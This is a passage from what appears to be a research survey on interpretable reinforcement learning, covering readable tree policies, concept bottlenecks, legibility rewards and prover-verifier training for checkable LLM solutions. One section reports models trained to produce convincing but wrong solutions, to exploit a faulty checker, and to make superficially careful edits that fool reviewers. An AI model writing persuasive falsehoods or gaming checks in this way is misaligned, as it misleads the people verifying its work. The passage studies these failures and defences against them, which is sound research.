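Marton and colleagues measured how much reward was lost in conversion on a range of tasks by comparing each trained policy with the tree that people would read. They expressed the loss in standard deviations, where anything above 0.8 counts as large. The loss was 3.4 for imitation trees of depth 5, 2.5 for depth 8, and 3.1 for soft trees converted after training. For SYMPOL it was practically zero. Imitation trees can also be larger than necessary. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance.

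A high rate of agreement with the network does not guarantee a good policy. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted trees to agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. One of the agents took the same action throughout the recorded games, so a tree with no tests would imitate it perfectly.

Some newer methods for building surrogates check where the imitation fails. Deproost and colleagues divide the states into regions, each with its own simple linear formula. They use the original agent's Q-values to find states where a formula chooses poor actions, and add new regions there. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) extracts logical rules for each action and measures how well each action's rules match the agent's behaviour. Measuring each action separately is useful because the rules could describe "hold the heading" well and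 "turn right" badly.

| Method | What learns from reward | What people read | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree, converted after training | The soft tree | An ordinary tree derived from it | Built in if the agent then follows the ordinary tree |
| SYMPOL | An ordinary tree | The same tree | Built in |
| Iterative bounding | A network that receives only bounds | An exactly equivalent tree | Built in |
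| VIPER | An unrestricted network | A tree that imitates it | Post-hoc |

Developers can also discard the network and let the agent follow VIPER's tree. Users can then read the policy the agent follows, so how closely the tree matches the network no longer matters to them. The agent may still earn less reward than it would with the network.

### Policies that act on named concepts

A tree is of little use to readers who don't know what its inputs mean. Qian and colleagues use a neural network to condense the game screen into 16 numbers, and their trees test those numbers. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gives a formula for a Ms. Pac-Man agent that begins 7.37 + 0.000277x₂ − 0.000194x₄. A reader could do the arithmetic without learning whether x₂ has anything to do with ghosts. Qian and colleagues also had a language model describe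 their policies in words, but this can't help much unless someone knows what the numbers stand for.

A concept bottleneck makes the policy work with things that people can name. The policy has two parts:

π(s) = f(g(s))

The first part, g, turns the state into concepts, such as "the door is closed". The second part, f, chooses an action from those concepts alone. To learn g, the agent needs examples of states with the correct concepts attached, and supplying them can be very expensive. An earlier method trained both parts at once and needed labels throughout, which in the experiments of Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, meant millions of them. LICORICE needs far fewer:

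| Game | Concepts | Labels with LICORICE | Labels with the earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 12 | 300 | 4 million |
| DynamicObstacles | 11 | 300 | 1 million |
| PixelCartPole | 4 | 500 | 4 million |
| Boxing | 8 | 3,000 | 15 million |
| Pong | 7 | 5,000 | 10 million |

Both methods earned close to the maximum reward in all five games, although LICORICE made more concept errors in Pong. If a person took ten seconds per label, labeling DoorKey would take 50 minutes with LICORICE and more than 11,000 hours with the earlier method.

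LICORICE needs fewer labels partly because it collects them over several rounds. In each round, the agent plays with its current policy, learns concepts from newly labelled states, and then learns to act while g stays fixed. The labels therefore also cover situations that only a skilled agent reaches. When Ye and colleagues used a single round for PixelCartPole, the agent got only 53 per cent of the maximum reward. LICORICE also skips many states at random, because consecutive ones are nearly identical. It trains several versions of g as well, and requests labels for the states where they disagree most.

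These budgets don't account for human error, because software labelled the states using concepts taken from the games' code or memory. Ye and colleagues also tried labels from GPT-4o, a language model that can interpret images. With those labels, the agent reached 83 per cent of the maximum reward in DoorKey and 88 per cent in DynamicObstacles, but less than 25 per cent in the other three games. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so current models may well do better.

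Users can correct a concept while the agent is running. In DoorKey, changing the value for whether the door is open was enough to change the agent's action. In a simulation where Ye and colleagues corrupted the concepts, reward rose as they corrected more of them. A person who notices that the agent has misread the scene could therefore correct the error without retraining it.

However, f is a neural network in LICORICE, so people can see which concepts are available to the agent, but not how it gets from them to an action. Replacing f with a decision tree would presumably solve this, but would bring the usual difficulties of training one.

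The researchers chose the concepts in these experiments, but air traffic controllers could supply concepts they already use, such as which aircraft limit a manoeuvre. Their choices would then directly shape what the agent learns. Concept explanations can also shape the reward, in which case the policy does not have to act on the concepts.

### Whether readable policies earn less reward

Hinkenhuis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System*, call the trade-off between performance and explanation quality "fundamental" for any predictive model. They do not test this, and they cite an earlier system for predicting students' results that became easier to interpret without losing accuracy. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, claim only that practitioners in critical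 settings often choose simpler algorithms and accept lower performance. *BASIL* (2025) instead treats readability as a source of strength. Its short evolved rules matched or beat deep Q-networks on three tasks, but all three are simple control problems.

Part of the dispute comes from confusing the best possible policy with the policy that training finds. A large enough network can imitate any small tree as closely as needed, so restricting the policy to a small tree cannot raise the best achievable reward. But training often fails to find the best policy, and it may get closer when there are fewer policies to search.

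The results of Marton and colleagues include both outcomes. Each figure is an average over 25 test runs, and higher is better:

| Task | SYMPOL tree | Imitation tree, depth 8 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Swing up a two-part arm | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Drive up a hill | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Swing up a pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Land a spacecraft | −57 | −150 | 241 |
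| Get past lava to a goal | 0.953 | 0.799 | 0.760 |

Making the policy readable reduced performance little or not at all on the first three tasks, but reduced it a great deal on the spacecraft landing task. On the lava task, the SYMPOL tree did better than the network. All methods trained for a million steps on that task, so the network might have caught up with more training.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) restates these results and notes that trees suit environments described by distinct categories, such as whether a square contains lava. Landing a spacecraft depends on combinations of continuous quantities, such as speed relative to height. A tree that tests one input at a time must approximate a sloping boundary with many small steps. Tests that combine inputs need fewer steps, but Deproost and colleagues note that people find them harder to read than simple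 comparisons.

Larger comparisons also give mixed results. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* covers roughly 40,000 imitations of trained networks. Small networks tended to do best on simple control tasks, and trees on Atari games where the agent receives a list of objects instead of pixels. On simulated robots, even the best imitation method did worse on average than the original networks. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that a tree method beat the neural networks in 4 of 17 environments.

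The evidence from 2026 is similar. Qian and colleagues report that their surrogates perform competitively and that trees generally outperform linear formulas. One likely reason is that linear regression treats action numbers as quantities. If action 2 is "up" and action 6 is "down", an output halfway between them selects action 4, which may be unrelated to either. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, simplified trees while maintaining high performance. They reran the policy to check the effect of each proposed cut.

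A general trade-off between readability and performance is a poor reason to reject a readable policy without trying one. On some tasks a readable policy performs just as well, and the only reliable way to find out is to train both kinds on the task. The comparison should include a directly trained tree, since a tree that imitates another policy badly is little evidence of how well trees can perform.

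### How people read and edit policies

There is little evidence on how well people can use readable policies, and studies often fail to separate people's preferences from their performance.

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* reports a study in which 15 participants used a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network for balancing a pole. With each one, they worked out what the agent would do in five states. They rated the tree and the list as significantly more usable and interpretable than the network, and took significantly less time with them, even though the researchers had simplified the network's weights to spare participants tedious arithmetic. Participants who later saw the unsimplified network said they would have given up if they had been asked to use it.

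The paper reports ratings and times but not how many predictions were correct. The study therefore shows that people like working with small trees and lists and can do so quickly, but not whether they make fewer mistakes. Participants could also look at the policy, which is easier than anticipating an agent's behaviour from memory, as a busy operator might have to.

*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees*, from the same line of research, did measure how accurately people predicted actions using each of its two formats, text and a decision tree. People preferred the text but predicted actions better with the tree.

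In the cooking game of Paleja and colleagues, editable trees did better than read-only ones, which suggests that changing the policy helped people more than just understanding it. The trees still did worse than the opaque agents, and all the learned agents did worse than a simple hand-written strategy for cooperating. Readability therefore didn't make up for the lost performance in this game, but it could be more valuable where people need to check an agent before they let it act.

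Marton and colleagues give an example of such a check. They trained a tree to cross a small grid with lava, where the goal was always in the top right corner. The agent solved the task every time. But when they read the tree, they saw that it only kept an empty space on the agent's left and avoided lava, so the agent was in effect following the wall and had not learned to look for the goal. As expected, it got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. They then retrained it with random positions, and the new tree solved the varied grids.

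Neural networks failed in the same way, and their good training scores did not reveal the fault. This is persuasive evidence that a readable policy can help developers. However, the people who read the tree had invented the method, so the evidence doesn't show that an operator would have spotted the fault.

### How large a readable tree can be

There seems to be no experiment that measures the depth at which people begin to fail at reading policy trees, so any fixed depth limit is a guess. A full tree of depth 2 has 3 tests and 4 endings. Each further level roughly doubles the size, so a full tree of depth 7 has 127 tests and 128 endings, or 255 nodes. SYMPOL starts with trees of this size, but removing redundant paths leaves about 50 nodes on average. Marton and colleagues call these trees small and interpretable without having tested them on users. They give the size of VIPER's trees as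 1,000 nodes.

Whether 1,000 nodes are too many depends on what the reader has to do. To follow a single decision, people need to read only one path, which has about nine tests in a balanced tree of that size. To understand the whole policy, they have to read about 500 paths. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly points out that a computer can always list the rules behind an action of VIPER's tree, but people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. A small neural network may even be easier to understand as a whole than a very deep tree.

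A tree with a thousand nodes may be fine for an engineer who uses software to check that the policy never enters a forbidden state, the kind of use VIPER's developers intended. A developer looking for a fault can spend an afternoon reading 50 nodes. Some laypeople in the *EUCA* interviews struggled with a tree of two layers. Operators probably fall between developers and laypeople, depending on their training and how much time they have. Milani and colleagues note that some readable forms take effort to learn, which makes them more suitable when the benefit lasts. A controller who works with the same agent every day has more reason to learn to read its policy than a patient who encounters an agent once.

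Highlighting the path for the current case would help operators, who could then ignore the rest of the tree, but it would not help an inspector who has to approve the whole policy. Developers should therefore find out who will read the tree, and for what purpose, before they set its maximum size. They should do this before training because, as the pothole road shows, cutting down the best deep tree does not produce the best shallow one. If operators have time for only three tests, the agent should learn under that limit from the start, and the developers can then measure how much the limit reduces the reward.

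## Putting explanations into the training signal

Developers can change the reward, or the feedback that people give during training, instead of restricting the form of the policy. The agent may then choose actions that people can more easily explain, anticipate or check. The main worry is that training will favour convincing explanations, whether or not they are true.

### Rewarding moves that have an explanation

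In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) use one model both to determine when the agent gets extra reward during training and to explain the agent's moves afterwards. They tested it on the spacecraft-landing task and on Connect 4, a game in which two players drop tokens into columns and try to line up four.

Each explanation consists of concepts, which must come from human knowledge of the task, relate to the goal and apply to many situations. In chess, "king safety" qualifies, but "higher Q-value" and a knight's presence on a certain square do not. The five concepts for Connect 4 are winning, blocking the opponent's win, controlling the centre, making three in a row, and making three in a row that the opponent has already blocked. A fixed template turns the concepts for a move into a sentence, such as one recommending column 4 because it controls the centre and makes three in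 a row.

The model is a joint embedding, which means that it places two kinds of things in the same space. One network turns the positions before and after a move into a list of numbers. Another turns an explanation into a list of the same length. Training reduces this error, averaged over many pairs of a move and an explanation:

(distance between the two lists − y)²

Here y is 0 if the explanation fits the move and 1 if it doesn't. At a distance of 0.3, a matching pair has an error of 0.09 and a mismatched pair an error of 0.49, so training pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart. To explain a new move, the program looks up the nearest explanation. It retrieved a wrong one 13.9 per cent of the time in Connect 4 and almost never in the landing task.

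Connect 4 normally gives a reward only at the end of the game, which makes learning slow. State2Explanation uses the same lookup to give the agent a small extra reward whenever the nearest explanation contains a concept. Developers still have to set the size of the reward for each concept, which Das and colleagues did for Connect 4 by trying many values.

The Connect 4 agent needed about 200,000 fewer training samples to reach the same win rate as an agent without the extra rewards. It learned about as fast as an agent whose extra rewards came from exact rules, so the wrong explanations did little harm. In the landing task, the agent matched one trained with the existing expert-designed reward. This match is less impressive because Das and colleagues took the concepts for the task from that reward function.

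The saving in Connect 4 also leaves out a lot of earlier training. The embedding model learned from about 3 million examples, and the positions in them came from an already trained expert agent. Rules labeled these positions with concepts, and developers who have such rules can use them to shape the reward directly. The method would be more useful where only people can recognize the concepts. Das and colleagues suggest collecting the concepts from crowd workers or from players who think aloud, but they have not tried this.

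#### What people learned from the explanations

To test the explanations, Das and colleagues had 75 people play three scored games of Connect 4, watch a well-trained agent play, and then play three more. People who saw concept explanations improved significantly more than those who saw no information, those who saw only the agent's next move, and those who saw the move with the values of all the options. The concept group did about as well as people whose explanations came from the exact rules.

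In the landing task, with 105 people, the same kind of explanation didn't help. The agent acts many times a second, and "decreases speed" was true of almost every action. Explanations led to a significant improvement only after two changes. One dropped concepts that didn't matter at that moment, and the other merged repeated steps into a single instruction, such as alternating the left and right engines for the next four steps. Neither change altered the learning algorithm, so even here much of the benefit depended on how the explanations were displayed.

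The scores are a questionable measure because they are the average reward per move under the reward function used to train the agent, which gives points for the concepts themselves. A Connect 4 player who had read several times that the centre is valuable could score higher by playing there, without winning more games. Playing better also doesn't show that a player understands the agent. The model matches a move to a concept that fits it, and would give the same explanation for any agent that made the same move. Rewarding the concept during training makes it more likely that the concept influenced the agent's values, but nothing checks that it was the reason for a particular move.

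### Rewarding behaviour that an observer can follow

An agent can also make itself easier to understand through its actions alone. Behaviour is legible if an observer can infer the agent's goal early, and explicable if it matches what the observer expects. Both fit the same general form:

total = task reward + w × observer score

The observer score comes from a model of the person watching, and the weight w sets how much it counts. For legible behaviour, the score can be the probability that the observer assigns to the agent's true goal. For explicable behaviour, it can be the probability that the observer would have expected the action.

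In an invented airspace with a left and a right exit, an aircraft is heading for the left one, and a controller at first considers both equally likely. The model of the controller assumes that an aircraft bound for the left exit turns left early with probability 0.8, and one bound for the right exit with probability 0.2. After an early left turn, the controller's probability for the left exit is therefore

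(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

The aircraft can fly straight down the middle and turn late, or turn early and take a slightly longer route. The observer score here is the probability of the left exit, averaged over the flight.

| Route | Task reward | Observer score | Total with w = 5 | Total with w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late turn | 94 | 0.6 | 97 | 100 |
| Early turn | 92 | 0.9 | 96.5 | 101 |

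The late turn is better with a weight of 5, and the early turn is better with a weight of 10. The choice changes at about 6.7, where the early turn's gain of 0.3 in the observer score, multiplied by the weight, equals its loss of 2 in task reward. If the agent received the probability itself as a bonus at every step, it could collect more by circling near the left exit. The logarithm of the probability avoids this because it is never above zero.

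*Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) describes learned policies of this kind. In a grid with three possible goals, the legible agent moved to a wall next to its goal, choosing one that ruled out the other goals, and then followed it. For one goal, it kept to the middle of the grid to avoid approaching the other two.

Legible and explicable behaviour can conflict. An early turn reveals the exit but could surprise a controller who already knows the exit and expects the shortest route. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) proposes a third aim for observers who know the goal. The planner looks for a plan whose first few actions let them guess the rest.

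The weak point is the model of the observer. In the grid experiment, this model used the agent's own Q-values, which no human observer has. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) acknowledges that people's expectations are not directly available, so developers have to estimate them. The model also has to include what the observer can see. In a maze from *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), the observer could see only three squares, and the best legible route crossed one of them early to reveal where the agent was going.

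Studies with people support the general idea, but those cited here concern planned behaviour, not learned policies. In *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (2021), people judged a robot that moved medical kits to where a person would need them. With the baseline behaviour, only 6 of 31 participants in one study and 6 of 27 in another recognized that the robot was helping, so useful behaviour can easily go unnoticed. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes an earlier study by Dragan and colleagues, in which people significantly preferred a robot arm's legible movements to movements that merely avoided obstacles or had the lowest cost. This preference does not establish how large a developer should make w.

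### Letting a person's preference steer learning

Asking users what they want the agent to do is simpler than modelling what they expect. Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2025), in *What is behind the curtain?*, describe a method called preference shielding for a robot that learns to cross a grid. They had presented an earlier version in *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (2023). A shield is a program that checks each action before the robot carries it out:

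1. The agent picks an action.
2. If the action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a random safe one.
3. If the user's preferred action is safe and has a Q-value at least as high as the current choice, the shield switches to it.
4. If the final action differs from the agent's original choice, the robot explains the change by describing what would have happened otherwise.

The reward stays the same, and the preference changes which actions the agent tries and learns from. The preference has the most influence early in training, when many Q-values are still equal and the agent often acts at random. A trained agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, so the preference matters only when actions tie for the highest value. This protects performance, but users may not get their preference when it matters to them.

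Each of the study's 26 participants placed obstacles and a goal on the grid and chose one of four preferences: pass obstacles clockwise, pass them anticlockwise, keep north or keep south. Everyone then watched the robot learn under four conditions, with and without the preference and with and without explanations, in random order. They rated how well they understood the robot's movements, how well they knew what it would do next, and how far it behaved as expected. Angelopoulos and colleagues combined the three ratings into a transparency score.

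| Higher transparency score | Lower transparency score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Preference and explanations | Explanations only | below 0.001 |
| Preference and explanations | Neither | 0.002 |
| Preference only | Explanations only | 0.030 |
| Preference and explanations | Preference only | 0.036 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two conditions were equivalent. Four conditions make six pairs, and a strict correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.008. Only the first two results meet that standard. So there is good evidence that the combination works better than ignoring people's preferences, but only weak evidence that explanations add anything once the robot follows those preferences.

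Explanations alone did not score significantly higher than ordinary learning without explanations or the use of participants' preferences. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that participants felt disregarded when the robot explained itself but ignored their preference. The study design may have caused this, since everyone had to state a preference even in the conditions that ignored it. Users who hadn't been asked for a preference might have valued the explanations more. All the measures were ratings, so the study doesn't show whether anyone could predict the robot's next move.

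Following a preference can slow learning. The agent collected reward faster than it did without a shield when the preference was to go north or clockwise, which happened to suit the route to the goal, but more slowly when the preference was to go south or anticlockwise.

### Feedback that includes a reason

So far, the person has told the agent what to do but not why. Giving reasons can make feedback more informative, because a single judgement often has many possible causes.

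Preference-based reinforcement learning shows the problem well. A person compares two recordings of the agent and picks the better one. A reward model, which is a network that predicts how much people will like something, learns from many such choices. It usually assumes that

P(first is preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that it gives to the two recordings. If the first total is higher by 2, the predicted probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit people's choices.

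Suppose a controller prefers one 300-step flight to another because the second turned towards the no-fly zone at step 150. The choice alone does not show which step was wrong. The reward model might learn to reward left turns or short flights, and ruling these out would take many more comparisons. In *Tell Me Why*, Karalus (2024) proposes that people give a step-level explanation along with their preference. The controller could then point to step 150.

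EXPAND, a method that Guan and colleagues published in 2021, does something similar for images. A person marks an action as good or bad and also marks the parts of the image that matter for the decision. The program then makes copies of the image, alters everything else in them, and trains the agent to judge the actions the same way in every copy. Each explained judgement therefore provides many training examples, and the agent learns to ignore the parts of the image that the person didn't mark.

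This is useful in the learning phase of Retzlaff and colleagues' scheme, when domain experts give feedback but have limited time. But the reason reflects what the expert considers important, so if the expert overlooks part of the image, EXPAND trains the agent to overlook it too. Explaining something to the agent also does not teach it to explain anything in return.

### Tracing bad answers to their training data

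An explanation can also help correct an agent after training. Many language models learn from human preferences in the way just described. The "actions" are the words of a response, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) start from a bad response and look for the human comparisons that led to it.

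Each response is represented by its features, a list of numbers taken from the last layers of the reward model's network. Each training comparison is the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The reward model has learned to give high scores to these differences, so it should also give a high score to a response whose features are a weighted average of several of them.

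In an invented example, responses have two features, flattery and length, and a bad response has the values (0.6, 0.5). In one comparison, the preferred response was more flattering by 1.0 and longer by 0.2. In another, it was more flattering by 0.2 and longer by 0.8. Adding half of the first difference to half of the second gives (0.6, 0.5), so these two comparisons account for the bad response's high score. Real features don't have names like these, so people would read the comparisons themselves.

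Several sets of comparisons can often produce the same average. Liu and colleagues choose among them by closeness to the bad response, and use a fast approximate search because checking every possible set would take far too long. The correction then has two steps:

1. Adjust the reward model so that it no longer agrees with the comparisons found.
2. Train the language model on the prompts that went badly, using the new reward model, while keeping its responses to the other prompts close to what they were.

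The second step needs this restriction because a comparison that misleads the model on one prompt may be useful on another. Liu and colleagues report that the method improves on ordinary training from human feedback.

The explanation is post-hoc, since the original training was not designed with it in mind, but it still changes what the model learns. It has no human audience. The algorithm uses the comparisons directly, and open-source reward models select the bad responses, with people only helping to set the threshold. The method is meant for cases where some comparisons are misleading. If the model fails because the data lacks relevant comparisons, there is no bad data to remove.

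### Training language models to write checkable solutions

When a language model solves a problem, its written solution can help a person decide whether to accept the answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions much less useful for this. As training went on, their model solved more grade-school maths problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

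OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors with highly optimized solutions as with less optimized ones. The time limit probably accounts for part of this, since a long solution is harder to finish reading in 45 seconds.

The remedy was to train a large model, the prover, together with a verifier that had used about a thousandth of the computing power. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and then the prover trains in two roles. Both roles reward solutions that the verifier rates highly, but the solutions must be correct in the "helpful" role and incorrect in the "sneaky" role. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so it learns to catch the same tricks.

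The reward depends on how far the verifier's rating is above average. If a solution is rated 0.8 above average, a helpful prover gets 0.8 if the answer is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong. The signs are reversed for a sneaky prover. Any solution rated below average gets −1, even a correct one that the verifier cannot follow.

In the main human test, 75 people made almost 16,000 judgements. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four people who did no better than chance. People's accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose over the rounds, and by the end it equalled their accuracy on the model's original, simple solutions. They also needed less time. This is striking because the training used no human judgements of clarity.

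This training improved the model's accuracy only half as much as training for correct answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Training was unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than the prover. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become more robust and the solutions remained hard to read.

#### What newer work adds

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the earlier cost at 60 per cent of problems solved instead of 80. They avoid it by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then learns to rewrite its solution so that a small verifier can check it. On a set of 1,024 school maths problems, the results were:

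| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in 2024 | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared. But the single prover did so badly that part of the gap may have another cause. Kim and Lee suggest that it did badly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, which is encouraging, but they ran no test with people, so we don't know whether people make fewer mistakes with them.

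Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use human examples instead of a verifier's judgement. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell human solutions from the model's, and the reward is

1 if correct, otherwise 0 × probability that a human wrote it

A correct solution that looks 90 per cent likely to be human-written receives a reward of 0.9, while an incorrect one receives nothing, however human it looks. Training with this reward raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent on a set of programs with bugs, and the model's changes stayed about as small as those human programmers had made. Training for correctness alone reached similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs despite being instructed not to. Small changes are presumably easier to review, though Damani and colleagues measured the size of the changes, not how well people could review them.

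Most reasoning models get no such training, and their reasoning varies widely in how useful it is to others. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave parts of 84,396 reasoning records from 12 models to much weaker models and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. The correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was weakly negative, at −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th for helping weaker models. Kimi-K2-Thinking came first for helping them and third for accuracy, so a capable model can be easy to follow.

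Roytburg and colleagues also found that the scores of open-source reward models did not track this kind of legibility, so a developer who trains with such scores can't assume that the reasoning will become easier to follow. However, the readers in the study were small language models, and long, repetitive records often did well on legibility. A person with limited time might prefer shorter, less repetitive ones.

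### Persuasive explanations that are not true

If an agent is rewarded when people accept its explanations, training will reinforce whatever makes people accept them, and a persuasive falsehood may work as well as the truth. This happened in versions of two of the experiments above.

Kirchner and colleagues rewarded one prover only for getting high ratings from the verifier. They ran each round until fewer than 20 per cent of its answers were correct, and by then it was producing wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. Damani and colleagues trained one model only to look human. It learned to make small, human-looking changes to the programs but did not fix more bugs. For a hurried reviewer, such changes could be worse than an obvious rewrite because they look like careful work.

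One safeguard is to reward an explanation only if the answer is correct. This worked well for Damani and colleagues, including on a number puzzle with a deliberately faulty checker. True accuracy on the puzzle rose from 20 to 60 per cent with little cheating, while the model trained on the checker alone learned to exploit the fault. The human examples must have made the difference, since the faulty checker also rewarded cheating. In the prover-verifier game, a strict version of this rule worked less well than the reward described earlier. The two roles quickly developed different styles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognize the style instead of the errors.

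Another safeguard is to train the verifier on deceptive solutions. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training new sneaky provers against the verifiers from each round. Later verifiers took longer to deceive, and after the first round of training, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. But the process also produces a model that is good at writing subtle errors. In a pilot study, people got worse at spotting its mistakes over the rounds. This evidence is weak because only ten people took part and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

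Kim and Lee's translator must always give the solver's answer, even when it is wrong, so it could end up making wrong answers convincing. To reduce this risk, they designed the reward so that when the solver is wrong, a translation with an above-average rating gets less reward the more convincing it is. On new problems, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time. They call this faithfulness, but it concerns only the final answer, so the translator could replace the solver's reasoning with a completely different argument and still count as faithful.

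All these safeguards help to ensure that the answer is right, but not that the explanation reflects how the model reached it. Kirchner and colleagues accept this, and argue that in high-stakes settings correctness matters more than understanding. That is reasonable for a maths problem, where a valid proof is enough no matter how anyone found it, but less reasonable for a treatment recommendation, where a doctor may want to know whether the agent took a patient's kidney disease into account.

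*Shielded RecRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve a language model's explanations of product recommendations, while blocking any effect on the system that chooses the products. The recommendations can't get worse, but the explanations can become more appealing without becoming more accurate about why the system chose a product. Embedded self-predictions and concept bottlenecks are less prone to this problem, because the agent can't improve the explanation without also changing what it does.

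The safeguards also need reliable answers to train on. Maths problems and programs with tests have such answers, but a sepsis patient receives only one course of treatment, and nobody learns how another would have turned out. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them, but they trained on a single set of maths problems and did not test this.

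Finally, someone has to check the explanations. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most research on verifying model outputs either uses verification for training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. It instead models a checker who can err. Developers could estimate the error rate for their own users by mixing convincing but wrong explanations with correct ones and counting how many of the wrong ones users accept.

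## Testing whether explanations help the people they are for

Researchers can test explanations by what people do with them, for example by counting how many false explanations people accept. Many user studies ask for opinions instead. When researchers have collected both opinions and measures of performance, people's opinions have usually been a poor guide to how well they did.

### What each objective measure rewards

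Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure how much an explanation changes what people do. They describe measures for debugging, when a developer examines an agent, and for teaming, when a person works alongside one. The last column of this table partly extends their account.

| Measure | What it rewards | Explanations it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | Explanations of a single decision | Any that name the action |
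| Identifying the agent's goal | Explanations of its overall purpose | Any that name the goal |
| Identifying its sub-goal | Explanations of the next handful of steps | Any that name the sub-goal |
| Finding a change of state that would alter the action | Policies that people can work through, such as trees | Counterfactual explanations, which often contain the answer |
| Time taken | Explanations that people take in quickly | None |
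| The team's score on a task | Explanations that help people get work done | None |
| Conflicts within the team | Explanations that help people and agents coordinate | None |

An explanation such as "turning left to go round the zone" might be just what an air traffic controller wants. But a test in which people predict the agent's next action has to exclude it, because they could copy the answer. The test can also be too easy. If an agent holds its heading 90 per cent of the time, someone who always answers "hold" will be right that often. And correctly predicting one turn is weak evidence that someone understands a flight of 315 steps.

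Goal identification covers the whole flight, but researchers have to train several agents with different rewards. Sub-goals fall in between and suit long tasks well. But nobody has an objective way to find an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers label it by hand, and the answer they count as correct is partly their opinion.

A team's score is closest to what matters in practice, but a skilled person with a good agent may score highly without any explanation. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend including a group that gets no explanation, or only a plain description of the agent's next action. Response time is easy to record but noisy, since a fast answer may be careless.

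### What ratings can and can't measure

*CausalXRL* (2026) is typical of studies that use ratings. Participants saw diagrams of the causes behind agents' decisions, then rated statements about understanding, satisfaction and trust. Average ratings ranged from 4.00 to 4.75, with the lowest for "I feel I can anticipate the agents' next moves". Researchers can test this ability directly by asking people to predict the next move.

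Qian and colleagues do include such a check, in which participants read a policy and work out which action it would take. In a separate task, participants watch pairs of game clips, one with the original policy and one with the readable policy, and rate their trust in each agent from 1 to 5. Qian and colleagues call this "trust calibration", but calibrated trust means trusting an agent more when it is right than when it is wrong. Trust ratings can't measure this unless researchers compare them with the agent's performance.

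Ratings are still useful because people may refuse to work with a tool they dislike, however much it helps them. A high rating combined with poor performance is also a sign that an explanation leaves people confidently mistaken.

### Identifying the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent

The goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues, described earlier, shows how large this mismatch can be. Its 100 participants answered four questions with each explanation, and guessing would give 25 per cent accuracy. The middle columns below combine answers marked "confident" or "very confident".

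| Explanation | Correct | Share of answers given with confidence | Correct when confident | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation in training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards, in text and a chart | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action, in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but their accuracy with the description was 24 points lower and barely better than guessing. The chart of expected rewards came second for accuracy but last for self-rated understanding, so a researcher who relied on the ratings would have chosen the description over the chart.

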